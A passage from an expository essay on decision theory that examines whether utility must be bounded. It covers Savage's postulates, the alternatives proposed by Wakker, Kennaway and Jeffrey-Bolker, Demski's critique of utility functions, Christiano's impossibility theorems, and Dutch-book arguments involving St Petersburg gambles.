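| There are separate events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. | P6 |
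| G and G⁺ are acts. | Every function from states to outcomes is an act |
| The agent can rank G and G⁺. | P1 |
| G⁺ is better than G, because they differ only if the first toss lands heads, and then G⁺ gives a better outcome. | P2 and P3 |
| G is at least as good as a truncated act that matches it through toss n and yields x₁ after that. | P7 for the later tosses, then P2 |
| The truncated act has an expected utility above n, so for large enough n it is better than any given outcome. | The theorem for finite-outcome acts |
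| G is therefore better than every outcome of G⁺, so G is at least as good as G⁺. | P7 |

The last step contradicts the claim that G⁺ is better than G. A similar argument rules out utilities with no lower limit.

The proof uses the infinite set of states only in its first step, which requires infinitely many non-overlapping events with positive probability, such as the first heads coming on toss one, toss two, and so on. P6 provides finer divisions than the proof needs. Wakker describes a similar result from Fishburn's later work on a framework by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which the outcomes of acts are themselves gambles with known probabilities. If the agent must rank every measurable act (roughly, every act whose outcomes depend on events that have probabilities) and the states divide into infinitely many events that all have positive probability, then utility must be bounded.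 Paul Christiano has since derived related contradictions from assumptions about infinite gambles, without using Savage's framework.

### The assumption that every function is an act

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization* argues that including every function as an act isn't restrictive, because we can add options without changing the agent's existing preferences. An agent with unbounded utility can satisfy all seven postulates when she ranks only acts with finitely many outcomes. But once we add the other acts, including G and G⁺, she can't keep those preferences and still satisfy the postulates.

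Savage's requirement is also very demanding. If the states are infinite sequences of coin tosses, there are uncountably many acts even with only two outcomes, and most of them have no finite description. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) criticizes the assumption that an agent has complete preferences over all these acts. An agent with a finite memory could reasonably refuse to rank acts she can't describe. But this wouldn't remove the contradiction, because she can describe G and G⁺ in a sentence or two.

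Ranking every act causes trouble even if utility is bounded. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves that, when there are countably many states, an agent who satisfies the postulates can't always prefer an act that is better in every state. Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. By P6 each has probability 0, although together they have probability 1. Savage's theory allows this because it only requires probabilities to add up correctly for finitely many events at a time. Suppose one act yields a utility of 0 in every state and another yields 1/n in state n. The first m states together have probability 0, and in the remaining states the second act yields less than 1/m. Its expected utility is therefore at most 1/m for every m, so it must be 0. The agent is indifferent between the two acts, even though the second is better in every state. P7 doesn't prevent this,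 because it only requires the second act to be at least as good.

The proof for uncountably many states uses an extra assumption from set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several ways to block this sort of failure, including restricting the set of acts and requiring probabilities to add up correctly for countably many events. Many theorists do both, assigning probabilities only to certain sets of states and counting only measurable functions as acts. They therefore have a reason to restrict Savage's set of acts that is unrelated to unbounded utility. But G and G⁺ are measurable, so this restriction doesn't exclude them, and an agent who wants unbounded utility needs a different one.

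### Axioms that allow unbounded utility

In *Unbounded Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1975) considers a set of gambles with given probabilities that contains every finite mixture of its members. He gives axioms that hold exactly when the agent ranks the gambles by expected utility and every gamble in the set has a finite expected utility. Utility can be unbounded even if some of the gambles have infinitely many outcomes. For example, the set could include a gamble that pays utility k with probability 2^-k, for k = 1, 2, 3, .... Its payoffs have no upper limit, but its expected utility is 2.

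The St Petersburg gamble can't belong to the set if its prizes are measured in utility. So if the set contains prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can't contain every countable mixture of its members, because mixing those prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would produce the St Petersburg gamble. Finite mixtures cause no such problem, because an average of finitely many finite numbers is finite.

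Other authors modified Savage's own theory. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (Toulet, 1986) relaxed completeness, the requirement that the agent rank every pair of acts. Wakker thinks this approach left many problems open, including how to define which acts the agent can compare. He also blames completeness for the bound on utility, and he drops only that requirement, keeping P6 and P7, the postulates most people blamed. He argues that once utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank all of them.

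Wakker's method starts with step acts, which divide the states into finitely many events and have one outcome on each. The agent's set of acts must include all of these. It can also include other acts, as long as it includes enough truncated versions of each one. Here a truncation from above replaces every outcome better than some cutoff with the cutoff itself, and a truncation from below does the same for outcomes that are worse. Wakker's main new condition, truncation-continuity, has two parts:

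- If the agent prefers an act f to a step act g, she still prefers some truncation of f from above to g.
- If she prefers a step act g to f, she still prefers g to some truncation of f from below.

Her preference can't depend entirely on what happens beyond every cutoff. Suppose a gamble pays 2^k if the first heads comes on an even toss k and costs 2^k if it comes on an odd toss. The outcomes contribute −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge. An agent might value this gamble at 0 and so prefer it to losing 1 for certain. By truncation-continuity, she must then still prefer it to losing 1 when the winnings are capped at some amount. But with any cap, the winnings contribute only a finite amount, while the losses still contribute −1 for every odd toss. The capped gamble is therefore worse than any certain loss, so her set of acts can't include the original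 gamble.

Truncation-continuity doesn't exclude the ordinary St Petersburg gamble. If an agent prefers that gamble to a step act worth 100, she also prefers the version with prizes capped at 2^100, which is worth 101. Wakker's general theorem excludes the gamble by separately requiring every act to be exactly as good as some step act, since the gamble is better than all of them. The agent can still rank acts whose utilities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has no upper or lower limit but has a finite average. Savage's postulates don't allow any act to have utilities distributed this way, even though statisticians use the normal distribution constantly.

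Richard Kennaway, in *Utility need not be bounded*, proposes treating infinite gambles as limits of finite ones. He compares this to finding the area under a curve. Mathematicians start with simple functions whose areas are obvious, extend the method by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no well-defined area. Similarly, Kennaway starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds their well-behaved limits. His axioms exclude the gamble with alternating wins and losses, using a criterion that doesn't mention utility. They allow the St Petersburg gamble and give it infinite utility.

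Kennaway's axioms allow every ranking that satisfies Savage's postulates, and others as well. But he can't distinguish between gambles with infinite utility. Adding 1 to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble doesn't make it any better, and G and G⁺ are equally good. So P2 fails for such acts, which blocks Fishburn's proof at the step where G⁺ is supposed to be better than G.

Kennaway's proposal has had less scrutiny than Fishburn's and Wakker's papers. According to a comment, apparently his, on *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, only one journal sent the paper out for review, and that journal raised no technical objections but decided the paper wasn't substantial enough to publish.

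The approaches differ as follows, where all prizes are in units of utility.

| Approach | What the agent has to rank | St Petersburg gamble | Gamble that pays k with probability 2^-k | Can utility be unbounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, finite version | Gambles with finitely many outcomes | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| Savage | Every function from states to outcomes | Impossible | Impossible | No |
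| Fishburn (1975) | A set of gambles with finite expected utility that contains all their finite mixtures | Excluded | Allowed | Yes |
| Wakker | All step acts, plus other acts with finite expected utility and enough of their truncations | Excluded | Allowed | Yes |
| Kennaway | Finite-outcome acts and their well-behaved limits | Allowed, with infinite utility | Allowed | Yes |

The framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker also permits unbounded utility, because it doesn't let us construct gambles at will.

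### Should we accept the bound or change the axioms?

Kennaway wrote his post after a disagreement with Harry Altman, who writes online as Sniffnoy. Both agree that Savage's postulates imply bounded utility. Altman takes this as a reason to accept the bound, while Kennaway takes it as a reason to think something is wrong with the postulates.

Altman starts from preferences and treats a utility function as a summary of them. An unbounded utility function can't summarize a ranking of all acts unless that ranking violates a basic principle of rational choice. On his view, then, the theorem doesn't prohibit a kind of value that people might otherwise have had. He also thinks we can't leave out the troublesome acts. An act is just a function, so if we can define it, the agent should be able to compare it with others.

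Kennaway replies that we can have good reasons to accept each axiom separately and still reject what they imply together. Since his own axioms allow unbounded utility, he argues, the theorem gives us no independent reason to accept a bound. Anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they imply a bound needs some other reason to believe in it, or the argument is circular. Savage himself avoids this charge because he chose his postulates before anyone knew they implied a bound. But for the same reason, their plausibility to him is little evidence that they are plausible for acts like G and G⁺.

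These acts can be excluded without appealing to their expected utility. Wakker states truncation-continuity entirely in terms of preferences between acts, and Kennaway's criterion doesn't mention utility either. Altman's position would be stronger if the only way to exclude the acts were to say that their expected utility is infinite. Utilities in Savage's theory come from preferences, so we can't use them to decide which preferences the agent needs to have.

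Rejecting P7 is another option, and Altman acknowledges that it may do little harm. A bookmaker who offers only finite gambles couldn't exploit an agent for violating P7, since the other six postulates cover those gambles. But without P7, the agent's utilities no longer determine how she ranks acts with infinitely many outcomes, so she would need another way to choose between them.

A commenter on Kennaway's post raises a different objection. Suppose a stranger claims to be God and offers, for $1,000, to let you play the game with alternating wins and losses, with the payoffs in a divine bank account. Some people give such claims a small positive probability, and they can say whether they would accept. Under a theory that excludes the game, these people either have no utility function or have one that ignores some of their preferences. The commenter compares this to claiming to escape Kenneth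 Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting by leaving out the elections where the voting system fails.

Kennaway answers that he gives the offer essentially no credence and that such games fall outside his theory. He adds that he excludes less than Savage does, since his axioms allow every ranking that Savage's do. That is true of rankings, but the objection is about which acts the theory covers. Savage's theory restricts the agent's utilities so that she can rank every act, including games with unlimited payoffs in dollars. With bounded utility, the stranger's game has a finite value to her, and she can decide whether to pay. Under Kennaway's theory she can value money without limit, but then she can't use the theory to decide whether to accept the stranger's offer.

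Hájek and Smithson's point about contagion extends the problem to any ordinary act that might lead to such a gamble. An agent with unbounded utility might think that answering a letter has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the St Petersburg gamble. Fishburn's and Wakker's theories would then exclude answering the letter as well as the gamble. On Kennaway's theory, answering the letter would be exactly as good as playing the gamble for certain. If the letter might lead to the game with alternating wins and losses instead, the expected utility of answering it is undefined, however small the chance.

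## Can an agent value propositions instead of complete worlds?

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform. In the theory Richard Jeffrey presented in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, an agent instead assigns probabilities and values to propositions, such as "I go for a swim", and needs no separate list of outcomes or complete worlds. Her utility can be unbounded even though every proposition she considers has a finite value.

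### Propositions and their desirability

Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. But Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown. How good the swim is depends on how likely she thinks these things are. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of every proposition depends on probabilities in this way. A proposition's value, which he calls its desirability, is an average over the different ways it could be true.

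Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.02 to swimming and getting cramp, and 0.38 to swimming without cramp. If their desirabilities are −50 and 10, the desirability of swimming is (0.02 × −50 + 0.38 × 10) / 0.4 = 7. For any propositions A and B that can't both be true, the formula is

D(A or B) = [P(A) · D(A) + P(B) · D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is probability and D is desirability. Dividing by the total probability makes this the expected value given that A or B is true.

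The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. The agent's propositions form an algebra, which means that if it contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B". The algebra is atomless, so she can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, and no proposition describes a complete world. For example, "I swim and get cramp" divides into the case where she drowns and the case where she doesn't. The algebra is also complete, meaning that it contains the "or" of any collection of mutually exclusive propositions, even an infinite one.

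The agent ranks all the propositions except the impossible one. Her ranking must be transitive and continuous (in a sense that matters for the St Petersburg gamble), and it must satisfy two further axioms:

- **Averaging.** If A and B can't both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each of them.
- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive and equally good, and C is a better or worse proposition that excludes both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same must hold when any other proposition that excludes A and B replaces C.

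Impartiality lets us test whether two equally good propositions, A and B, are equally probable. If C is better than both and incompatible with either, and A is more probable than B, then A pulls the average down more, so "A or C" is worse than "B or C". The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every such C. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain this axiom only by assuming the expected utility theory it is supposed to support, but he thinks Savage's P4 has the same defect.

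Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any probabilities. But it still rules out propositions with probability 0. If B had probability 0, "A or B" would be as good as A, but averaging requires it to lie strictly between A and B. Averaging also rules out infinite desirability, because if A were infinitely good and B were not, "A or B" would be infinitely good too.

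### A utility with no upper limit

Bolker proved that any ranking that satisfies the axioms comes from some probabilities and desirabilities that obey the formula above. The agent doesn't need a utility function on complete worlds. If she does have one, the desirability of a proposition is the integral of her utility over the worlds where the proposition is true, divided by the proposition's probability (Bolker, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*).

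Suppose a machine picks a number x between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and 0 excluded, and the agent's utility is x^(-1/2), or 1/√x. This is 1 when x is 1 and 100 when x is 0.0001, and it has no upper limit. Its expected value is

∫₀¹ x^(-1/2) dx = 2

If she learns that x is below some number ε, the integral runs only from 0 to ε and equals 2√ε. Dividing by the probability, ε, gives a desirability of 2/√ε.

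| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x is below 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| x is below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 |
| x is below 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| x is below 10^-12 | 10^-12 | 2,000,000 | 0.000002 |

Learning that x is very small can raise her expected utility above any given number, but never to infinity. Among propositions about x with probability p, the best is "x is below p", so none of them has a desirability above 2/√p. This bound is always finite because the algebra contains no proposition with probability 0. Any other integrable utility function also gives every proposition a finite desirability, and some theorists defend unbounded utility in general by requiring integrability.

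### How much preferences reveal

The agent's preferences among propositions usually don't determine her probabilities. Broome states which other pairs of probabilities and desirabilities give the same ranking. We can replace D and P with

D′ = (aD + b) / (cD + d) and P′ = (cD + d) · P

as long as ad − bc is positive, cD + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities still add up to 1. If D has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0, because otherwise cD + d would be negative for some proposition. The probabilities then can't change, and the agent can only choose a new zero and unit for her desirabilities. Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, notes that this is the only case where preferences determine a single probability function.

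When desirability is unbounded in only one direction, we can always convert it into a bounded function. In the example above, setting a = 1/2, b = −1/2, c = 1/2 and d = 0 gives a second agent whose utility is 1 − √x, which is never above 1. She thinks small values of x are more likely than the first agent does. She gives "x is below ε" a probability of √ε, while the first agent gives it ε.

| Proposition | First agent: probability | First agent: desirability | Second agent: probability | Second agent: desirability |
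|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x is below 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| x is below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

If the first agent assigns a proposition desirability D, the second assigns it 1 − 1/D, so the two agents rank every proposition in the same order. We can't tell from these preferences alone whether an agent's utility has an upper limit. Broome concludes that unbounded desirability needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable.

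Savage's theory avoids this ambiguity because his agent ranks more things. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, study an agent who has already chosen an act and ranks events by how good it would be to learn that they had happened. With one act and finitely many outcomes, many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit her ranking. The more optimistic probabilities go with utilities that rise less steeply, as they do for the second agent. When Samet and Schmeidler combine consistent rankings for many different acts, only one pair fits them all.

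A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that direct judgments of probability can also distinguish the two agents. The first agent thinks x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, while the second gives "x is below 0.5" a probability of about 0.71.

But if utility is unbounded in both directions, no choice of a, b, c and d makes it bounded. It isn't clear what an agent's preferences must be like for it to have such a utility. The agent can't rank any proposition best or worst, but this is also true of many agents with bounded utility, including the second agent above. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque".

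### Demski's case against reductive utility

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses Jeffrey's framework to argue against a view Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a number, and a program can compute that number as accurately as we like. Demski hadn't seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thought many people assumed most of it.

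One of his arguments is that if worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, her utility function must include a method for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. She may know nothing about quarks, and if physicists later adopt a theory without them, she needs a new utility function for the new set of worlds (a problem known as an ontological crisis). Jeffrey's framework treats propositions about tables and chairs the same way as propositions about quarks, so she can value the proposition that her garden is beautiful without first translating it into physics.

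His other argument is about computability. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if she ever pushes a button and −10 if she never does. We can write each world as an endless string, with a 1 for each day she pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. However many zeros a program has read, a 1 could still come later, so the utility function is discontinuous and therefore uncomputable, even though it has only two values.

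But the agent can still calculate expected utilities. In Demski's example, she initially assigns probability 2^-(t+1) to pushing the button on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and probability 1/2 to never pushing it. After n days without a push, her probability of ever pushing it is 1/(1 + 2^n).

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
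| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

She can update these numbers every day without evaluating a complete world. Pushing the button guarantees her 10, so she would do it immediately.

Demski's own position relies more on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, than on Bolker's axioms. He admits that if waiting had some benefit, an agent using logical induction could put off pushing the button forever while believing she would eventually push it.

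### Would a utility function serve as well?

A critical reviewer commenting under Demski's post accepts that changing concepts are a real problem but argues that Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify a language for the propositions, explain how the agent revises the propositions' desirability after an observation, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also doubts that we need to give up utility functions. We could define one in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as people, and let the agent learn the physics as extra detail.

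The reviewer asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expected values the agent needs are computable. Demski's example depends on convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that coin tosses at the beginning of time determine a computer program, and the button goes down on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of what happens over any finite series of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant and can't be computed by any program. She can raise her lower bound by running more programs for longer, but she can't tell how far it is from the true value. Her expected utility is therefore uncomputable too.

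The first agent's utility of x^(-1/2) gives desirabilities that are easy to compute. If we write x as an endless string of binary digits, each finite beginning corresponds to an interval from some number l to some number h, and its desirability is 2/(√l + √h). No computable utility function on complete strings has these averages, because a computable utility function on binary sequences must be bounded. But this isn't a better example for Demski, because the agent's preferences don't require an uncomputable utility function. The second agent has the same preferences, and both her utility function, 1 − √x, and her probabilities are computable.

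One commenter argues that Demski made the button problem difficult by choosing a bad set of worlds. If the agent cares only about whether she ever pushes the button, two worlds are enough, and the utility function is a table with two entries. All the difficulty is then in the probabilities, which Jeffrey's agent needs as well. Demski answers that two worlds can't represent what the agent sees each day, and that if she also cared a little about how each day went, two entries would no longer be enough.

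In that discussion, Demski concedes that he has shown only that reductive utility has a plausible alternative, not that utility functions are a mistake. He also writes that he combined several separate points into a "false dichotomy" for illustration. Someone could reject the physical description of worlds and keep a utility function, or keep the worlds and allow the function to be uncomputable. His argument about concepts seems the stronger of the two, since it doesn't depend on finding preferences that no computable function can represent.

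A separate objection applies to anyone who chooses acts by their desirability. Broome describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think very alike. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other will act as she does. Being nice then has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty only 1.6. Yet being nasty gives a twin more whatever the other does, and neither twin's choice influences the other's. Broome thinks this may be a serious weakness in a theory of decision, but not in a theory of value, because learning that you were going to be nice would be good news. Some philosophers keep Jeffrey's propositions and add a causal rule for choosing between acts.

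### The St Petersburg gamble as a proposition

Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded, and the proof uses acts that attach ever better outcomes to coin tosses with chosen probabilities. Jeffrey's agent can't attach an outcome to an event. She can only join propositions with "or", and they keep the relative probabilities she already gives them. Broome gives the example of an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin can't control the weather, but Savage's agent has to rank the act anyway. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues against Savage that an agent shouldn't have to rank acts she considers impossible.

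To see the difference, divide the values of x in the earlier example into bands, where band k runs from 4^-k to 4^-(k−1).

| Band | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 8/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/64 | 16/3 | 1/4 |
| k | 3 · 4^-k | (2/3) · 2^k | 2^-(k−1) |

Each band is twice as desirable as the one before but a quarter as likely, so the last column adds up to 2. In Savage's theory, we could define an act that yields a prize as good as band k if a coin first lands heads on toss k, and this act would have infinite expected utility. In Jeffrey's theory, the closest proposition is that, for some k, the coin first lands heads on toss k and x is in band k. If the coin is independent of x, the probability for each k is 3 · 8^-k. The whole proposition then has a desirability of 14/9, which is less than 2.

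But an agent might believe that someone really has linked the prizes to the coin. Let S_k be the proposition that the first heads comes on toss k and she receives a prize worth 2^k. If she assigns probability q to the offer being genuine, S_k has probability q · 2^-k. Each S_k has finite desirability, and because the algebra is complete, it also contains the proposition S that one of them is true. The proposition that one of the first n is true has desirability n/(1 − 2^-n), which is more than n.

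Continuity prevents S from having a finite desirability. If S had one, some prize would be better than S, because the prizes have no upper limit. Continuity would then require "one of the first n is true" to be worse than that prize too, once n is large enough. But the desirability of "one of the first n is true" eventually exceeds the value of any given prize. Averaging doesn't allow S to have an infinite desirability either. So the problem can be stated in Jeffrey's framework, but no agent who satisfies the axioms can have these probabilities and desirabilities.

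Jeffrey's reply about the bank works only if the agent gives every such offer a probability of zero. Hájek points out that this conflicts with Jeffrey's view that beliefs need no foundation of certainties, a view that fits naturally with giving a positive probability to everything that isn't a contradiction. Jeffrey could instead require desirabilities to be bounded, but then no agent's preferences could determine a unique probability function. Hájek also finds it implausible that rationality requires bounded desirabilities.

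Hájek thinks Jeffrey's real solution is to restrict probabilities and desirabilities together. The two agents in the earlier example show how this works. Each satisfies the axioms, but if the first agent kept her utility of x^(-1/2) and adopted the second agent's probabilities, her expected utility would be infinite, even though neither the utility function nor the probabilities cause the problem on their own.

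Under this restriction, the agent could believe that the coin is fair and the bank honest if the prizes were worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, but she can't believe both if the prizes double each time, even though nothing about the coin or the bank has changed. She could become more suspicious of the bank as the prizes grow. For example, she could give a probability of 2^-100 to the first heads coming on toss 100, but a far smaller probability to that happening and the bank paying out 2^100. Many people would be suspicious in this way, but as Hájek observes, nothing in probability theory requires it.

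The restriction is only as well justified as the preference axioms it comes from. Transitivity looks like a requirement of rationality, but atomlessness and continuity look more like assumptions that make the mathematics work. Hájek offers one argument that violating these last two is irrational. An agent who gives a game infinite value would pay a million dollars to play it, or even for a one-in-a-trillion chance to play it. She would therefore willingly accept an almost certain loss of the money. This is a good reason not to give anything infinite value, but it doesn't show whether she should change her probabilities or her utilities.

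Jeffrey's theory still allows more than Savage's, because it rules out unbounded utility only in combination with certain beliefs, while Savage's postulates rule it out whatever the agent believes. If an agent thinks the St Petersburg offer might be genuine and values its prizes without limit, her attitudes violate Jeffrey's axioms, and she can't use the theory to work out how much to pay for the gamble.

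## What contradictions follow from unbounded payoffs and infinite gambles?

An agent whose utility for the St Petersburg prizes has no upper bound could try to replace Savage's and Jeffrey's axioms with weaker ones that allow the gamble. Dropping completeness and continuity doesn't help much. In 2022 Paul Christiano showed that much weaker assumptions about preferences contradict each other, even if the agent has no utility function. There are also arguments that her preferences would lead her to accept bets and trades that guarantee a loss. The main defense of unbounded utility is to restrict which gambles she can believe she faces.

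### Christiano's weak theorem

Christiano doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles, or that her preferences are transitive. He makes three assumptions:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline outcome and an endless series of others, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that she prefers an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise the baseline, to having the current one for certain. She also prefers an even chance of the first outcome in the series to the baseline itself.
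- **Dominance.** Take two endless lists of gambles. If she prefers every gamble on the second list to its counterpart on the first, she prefers a mixture of the second list to a mixture of the first with the same probabilities.

Suppose the baseline is no days in Heaven, the other outcomes are 1, 3, 9, 27 days and so on, and the agent assigns n days a utility of n. A gamble gives her no days with probability 1/2, 1 day with probability 1/4, 3 days with probability 1/8, 9 days with probability 1/16 and so on. We can describe this gamble in two ways.

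| Probability | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | even chance of nothing or 1 day |
| 1/4 | 1 day | even chance of nothing or 3 days |
| 1/8 | 3 days | even chance of nothing or 9 days |
| 1/16 | 9 days | even chance of nothing or 27 days |
| … | … | … |

In the second description, the chances of getting nothing add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The chance of 1 day is half of 1/2, the chance of 3 days is half of 1/4, and so on. The two descriptions therefore give every outcome the same probability. But in every row the agent prefers the second entry to the first, so by dominance she prefers the gamble to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

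Christiano points out that his argument works even if the outcomes don't double in value, as long as the agent will always accept some tiny fixed risk of ending up with the baseline in return for the next outcome. This makes his argument very similar to one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

The agent could give up dominance by treating all infinitely good gambles as equally good, as Kennaway's theory does, or by refusing to compare them. She would then have no reason to prefer such a gamble with an extra dollar added to every prize, or with the probability of every good outcome doubled. If everything she might do has some chance of leading to a St Petersburg gamble, she would also have no reason to prefer one act to another, a problem Hájek and Smithson call contagion. One commenter asks why giving up dominance should bother someone whose expected winnings are already infinite, and contagion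 is the reason.

### Good and bad outcomes together

Treating infinitely good gambles alike no longer works if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Christiano's strong theorem uses a series of outcomes that alternate between good and bad, each more than twice as important as the last. For example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent's utility is 1, −3, 9 or −27 if the first heads comes on toss 1, 2, 3 or 4, and so on. We can group the tosses in two ways.

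| Groups of tosses | Average utility in each group |
|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, … | −1/3, −3, −27, … |
| 1, 2–3, 4–5, … | 1, 1, 9, … |

If the first heads comes on toss 1 or 2, toss 1 is twice as likely, so the average for that group is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3. The same gamble is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing in the first grouping and all better than nothing in the second.

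The contradiction requires only what Christiano calls weak dominance, the principle that a mixture of gambles is better than a fixed outcome if every gamble in it is better, and worse if every gamble in it is worse. Full dominance compares two infinite lists of gambles, but here we only compare each group with getting nothing. If all the payoffs were good, every group would be better than getting nothing however we chose the groups, and weak dominance would cause no conflict.

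An agent could avoid the strong theorem by limiting how bad outcomes can be but not how good, or the reverse. Christiano finds this unappealing, and the weak theorem would still apply. The agent could also refuse to let good outcomes make up for bad ones. For example, it could minimize expected suffering, use expected pleasure only to break ties, and refuse to compare gambles where the relevant amount is infinite. Suffering and pleasure can then both be unlimited, but no amount of pleasure outweighs any suffering, so the alternating series can't be constructed.

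Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up weak dominance, so he proved another result without it. He assumes instead that if every gamble in a mixture is as good as a particular outcome, so is the mixture. Let the utilities be 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. Tosses 1–2 average 0, as do tosses 3–4 and every later pair, so the gamble is as good as nothing. But tosses 2–3, 4–5 and so on also average 0, so the gamble is an even chance of getting 1 or something as good as nothing. That makes it better than nothing, which contradicts the first conclusion.

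### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers favorable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) constructs one for agents with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The table shows the gain or loss from each bet, depending on when the first tails comes.

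| Bet | Toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Toss 5 (1/32) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 | +93 | 0.03125 |
| All bets, continuing forever | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 1 also loses 1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability 0. Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to 2. Yet if the agent takes all of them, she always loses exactly 1, because whenever she wins one bet, she loses 1 more than that on the next. The payoffs are in units of utility, so she needn't value money or anything else in proportion to its amount. As *Trust in Bayes* points out, her utility only has to grow without limit as she gets more of something, such as years of life.

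A comment on *Trust in Bayes* explains that the problem arises because the expected value of all the bets together differs from the sum of their expected values. If the agent stops after ten bets, she has a 1/1,024 chance of winning 3,069, and she loses 1 if tails comes within the first nine tosses. Her expected gain is about 1.999 and approaches 2 as she adds bets. But this gain depends on a prize that gets larger and less likely with each bet, and if she takes every bet, there is no final one on which to win it. With bounded utility, the prize couldn't keep growing to make up for its falling probability, so the expected value of all the bets together would equal the sum of their expected values.

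No finite number of these bets guarantees a loss, so the Dutch book can't arise in a model with finitely many choices. McGee admits that nobody faces infinitely many bets. But in a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, he writes that it would be surprising if agents could be rational only because they make finitely many choices.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1 than leaving it, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so if she follows this reasoning each time, she takes them all and is expelled. If she makes one decision about the whole set, she should choose some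 large finite number. If she decides piece by piece and can't commit her future self, Arntzenius and colleagues think she can be perfectly rational and still be expelled.

Eve's utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple to eat. Infinitely many choices can therefore lead to disaster even when payoffs are bounded, which weakens McGee's case for blaming the agent's utility function.

### A sure loss from two choices

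Russell and Isaacs describe a loss that involves only two choices. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns ticket A, which pays the winnings from a St Petersburg game. The owner of ticket B, which is for a game played with a different coin, offers to swap tickets and pay her $100. The trip to make the swap would cost her $50.

| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay home | ticket A |
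| Go and trade | ticket B plus $50 |
| Go but keep her ticket | ticket A minus $50 |

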